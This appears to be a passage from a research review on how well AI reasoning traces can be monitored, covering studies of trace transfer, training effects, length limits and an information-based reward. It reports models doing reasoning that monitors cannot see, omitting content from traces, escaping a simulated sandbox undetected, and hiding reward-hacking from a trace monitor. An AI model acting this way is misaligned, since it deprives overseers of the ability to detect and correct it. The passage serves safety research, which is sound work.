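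Models with longer traces tended to help weaker models more (correlation 0.68). Length did not fully explain this, because the ranking stayed fairly similar after the researchers removed its effect. The ranking also stayed similar when they used only the text before the correct answer first appeared.

The paper also reports that the most accurate models rank lowest, but this is overstated. GPT-OSS-120B fits the description, but Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 rank third and fourth for accuracy and first and third for transfer. The reported correlation between accuracy and transfer is −0.39, and it weakens to about −0.2 when calculated from the 12 models' overall ranks. The evidence for the trade-off with brevity is much stronger.

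Roytburg and colleagues then asked weak models to judge whether whole traces were correct, after a larger model had planted errors in some of them. On mathematics, the monitors' alarms were right more often for models with high transfer utility (rank correlation 0.90). On the logic puzzles, high transfer utility again went with fewer false alarms, but the monitors did not catch more of the errors. On science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. A small monitor may lack the knowledge to check a claim about chemistry, and a clearer trace cannot supply all of it.

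For GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics, F1 fell from 0.83 on planted errors to 0.47 on natural ones. Part of that fall may be an artifact of the metric, because F1 drops when errors are rarer and an accurate model makes fewer natural errors.

All of these results are correlations, so they do not show that raising transfer utility would improve monitoring. The readers were also all language models, and a step that helps a 1-billion-parameter model may be obvious to a person.

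### When training makes traces easier to monitor

Xiong and colleagues trained their two models on mathematics, code, science and instruction-following tasks, using only accuracy and format rewards. They scored monitorability with g-mean², mostly on hint tests. The table shows averages across both models. The first gains column gives the change from the starting model to the best result in the first 300 steps, and the second gives the change from that peak to later results.

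| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Taking the best of several measurements exaggerates the early gains a little, since some checkpoints score higher by chance. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. Adding a final stage of instruction-following raised Qwen3-4B's highest score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller model's from 0.42 to 0.57.

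Format rules also appear in instruction-following tasks, which commonly reward answers for meeting conditions that a program can check, such as a word count or a required layout. Unlike a fixed tag rule, these conditions vary and appear in the prompt. A model that has to find and satisfy them may learn to discuss the prompt in its trace. If so, it would also mention hints in the prompt more often.

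Xiong and colleagues found some support for this explanation in the models' attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier text. Where monitorability was higher, both the trace and the answer attended more to the prompt, but the answer did not attend more to the trace. The researchers warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which a model discusses its prompt openly but does not use its reasoning to reach the answer.

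One check was to change the conclusion at the end of a trace and record whether the answer changed too. In Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with high monitorability usually did well on this test. The results for the smaller model were mixed, so the warning still applies to it.

Two other conditions mattered when they trained the smaller model on mathematics:

| Condition during training | Average g-mean² |
|---|---|
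| Limit of 4,096 tokens | 0.36 |
| Limit of 6,144 tokens | 0.34 |
| Limit of 8,192 tokens | 0.29 |
| Easy problems | 0.39 |
| Problems of mixed difficulty | 0.36 |
| Hard problems | 0.21 |

Monitorability was better under the tighter length limit, and the 2026 replication similarly found more admissions of hint use after a length penalty. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a looser limit encourages diffuse, redundant reasoning. Guan and colleagues warn about stronger pressure on length. A limit that mainly cuts repetition could help monitoring even if a harsher one would remove useful steps.

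They attribute the poor result on hard problems to the scarcity of correct answers, which leaves training with little to reinforce. The format reward may also have contributed, since it has more influence on groups with few or no correct answers. A run without the format reward would show whether it did, but all their runs included it.

### Larger causes

Other changes in how companies build models probably matter more for monitoring than format rules do. OpenAI studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what appears in its trace, for which OpenAI has a separate set of tests. Lower perplexity in the base model (better prediction of ordinary text) improved the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, as did some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written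 data can increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, and neither result isolates the effect of a format reward.

These trends are hard to avoid because developers want better base models anyway. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post that collects evidence on the first trend, argues that improvements in perplexity reliably let models do more work without writing it down. The post also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal activity through the same layers several times. Looping would allow more steps of calculation before each token, which would weaken Korbak and colleagues' argument that long calculations have to pass through the text.

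Results from the UK's AI Security Institute are consistent with this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening faster than the institute had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives some of the figures. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model tested solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

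Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models do this without instructions.

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes it as better at avoiding monitoring. A model that needs less written reasoning is harder to monitor even if it hides nothing, so "avoiding" need not imply intent. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. She adds that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. In that paper, Korbak and colleagues also recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

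If reasoning traces become less informative, overseers will have to rely more on what models do. The institute tested monitoring of actions alone by having models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of the runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

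No study has compared these causes with format rules on a single scale. Some format rules clearly reduce the information in a trace, as the length penalty on gpt-oss-120b did. Format rules are also much easier to change than a base model or its architecture. A developer can remove a rule, train again and compare monitorability scores. OpenAI has released datasets and code for its tests so that others can make such comparisons, although some of the tests use private data.

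### Rewarding informative traces

Instead of only removing harmful rules, a developer could reward traces for being informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* uses an estimate of conditional mutual information as the reward. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $n$ traces, each followed by an output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after trace $k$. The reward for trace $i$ is

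$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar{p}_i}, \qquad \bar{p}_i = \frac{p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in}}{n}$$

Here $L_i$ is the output's length in tokens. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own trace with how likely it is, on average, after all the traces in the group.

Suppose there are four traces and the output is one token long. The model gives that token a probability of 0.8 after its own trace, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the reward is log(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If the probability is 0.8 after every trace, the reward is zero. A generic trace that could come before any answer therefore gets little reward, and padding adds nothing unless it makes the output more predictable. One drawback is that on easy questions, if every trace makes the same output almost certain, all the rewards are close to zero, however clear the reasoning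 is.

The method needs no monitor and no examples of misbehaviour, so the model does not learn to evade a particular monitor. It includes three precautions:

- It caps the rewards of the most informative quarter of traces in each group, so that training concentrates on the rest.
- It penalises changes in which output follows a given trace. Otherwise the model could raise its reward by giving words private meanings.
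- It applies the information reward only to the tokens of the trace, and the penalty only to the tokens of the output.

The researchers first tested the method on three models with damaged traces. One was gpt-oss-120b after 200 steps of compression. They trained it further on science questions and measured how much of the lost monitorability returned and how much of the token saving remained.

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token saving kept |
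|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Some of the lost reasoning could therefore return with little added length. The claim in the paper's abstract that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is too strong for the last two tests.

The second model had learned to cheat on short Python exercises and to hide the cheating from a monitor that read its reasoning trace. The table shows how well a monitor did before and after the new training.

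| Training | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward alone | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The information reward alone scores better on g-mean², at 0.44 compared with 0.36 when the penalty is added. In practice, an overseer might still prefer the version with the penalty. If 100 of 10,000 programs cheat, the monitor would catch about 37 of them with 386 false alarms when the model is trained with the penalty, and about 55 with 1,990 false alarms when it is trained without it. The model trained with the penalty also solved more of the exercises honestly.

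*Monitorability Is Trainable* also reports an improvement in the third model, which had become less monitorable after fine-tuning on artificial documents. In models without such damage, the training helped monitors predict unsafe responses. It also helped probes that read the models' internal activity, and made answers depend more on the reasoning.

A score can improve because the model now describes what it was already doing, or because it has started doing something else that is easier to describe. The reward favours both equally. It also favours any trace that predicts the output, whether or not the trace gives the real cause. For example, a neat argument for C that omits the professor's hint predicts the answer C very well, as does a full draft of the answer. The researchers found that monitorability and faithfulness improved together, so the models did not rely on such traces alone.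 But an overseer who wants to know why a model chose its answer would still need the hint test.
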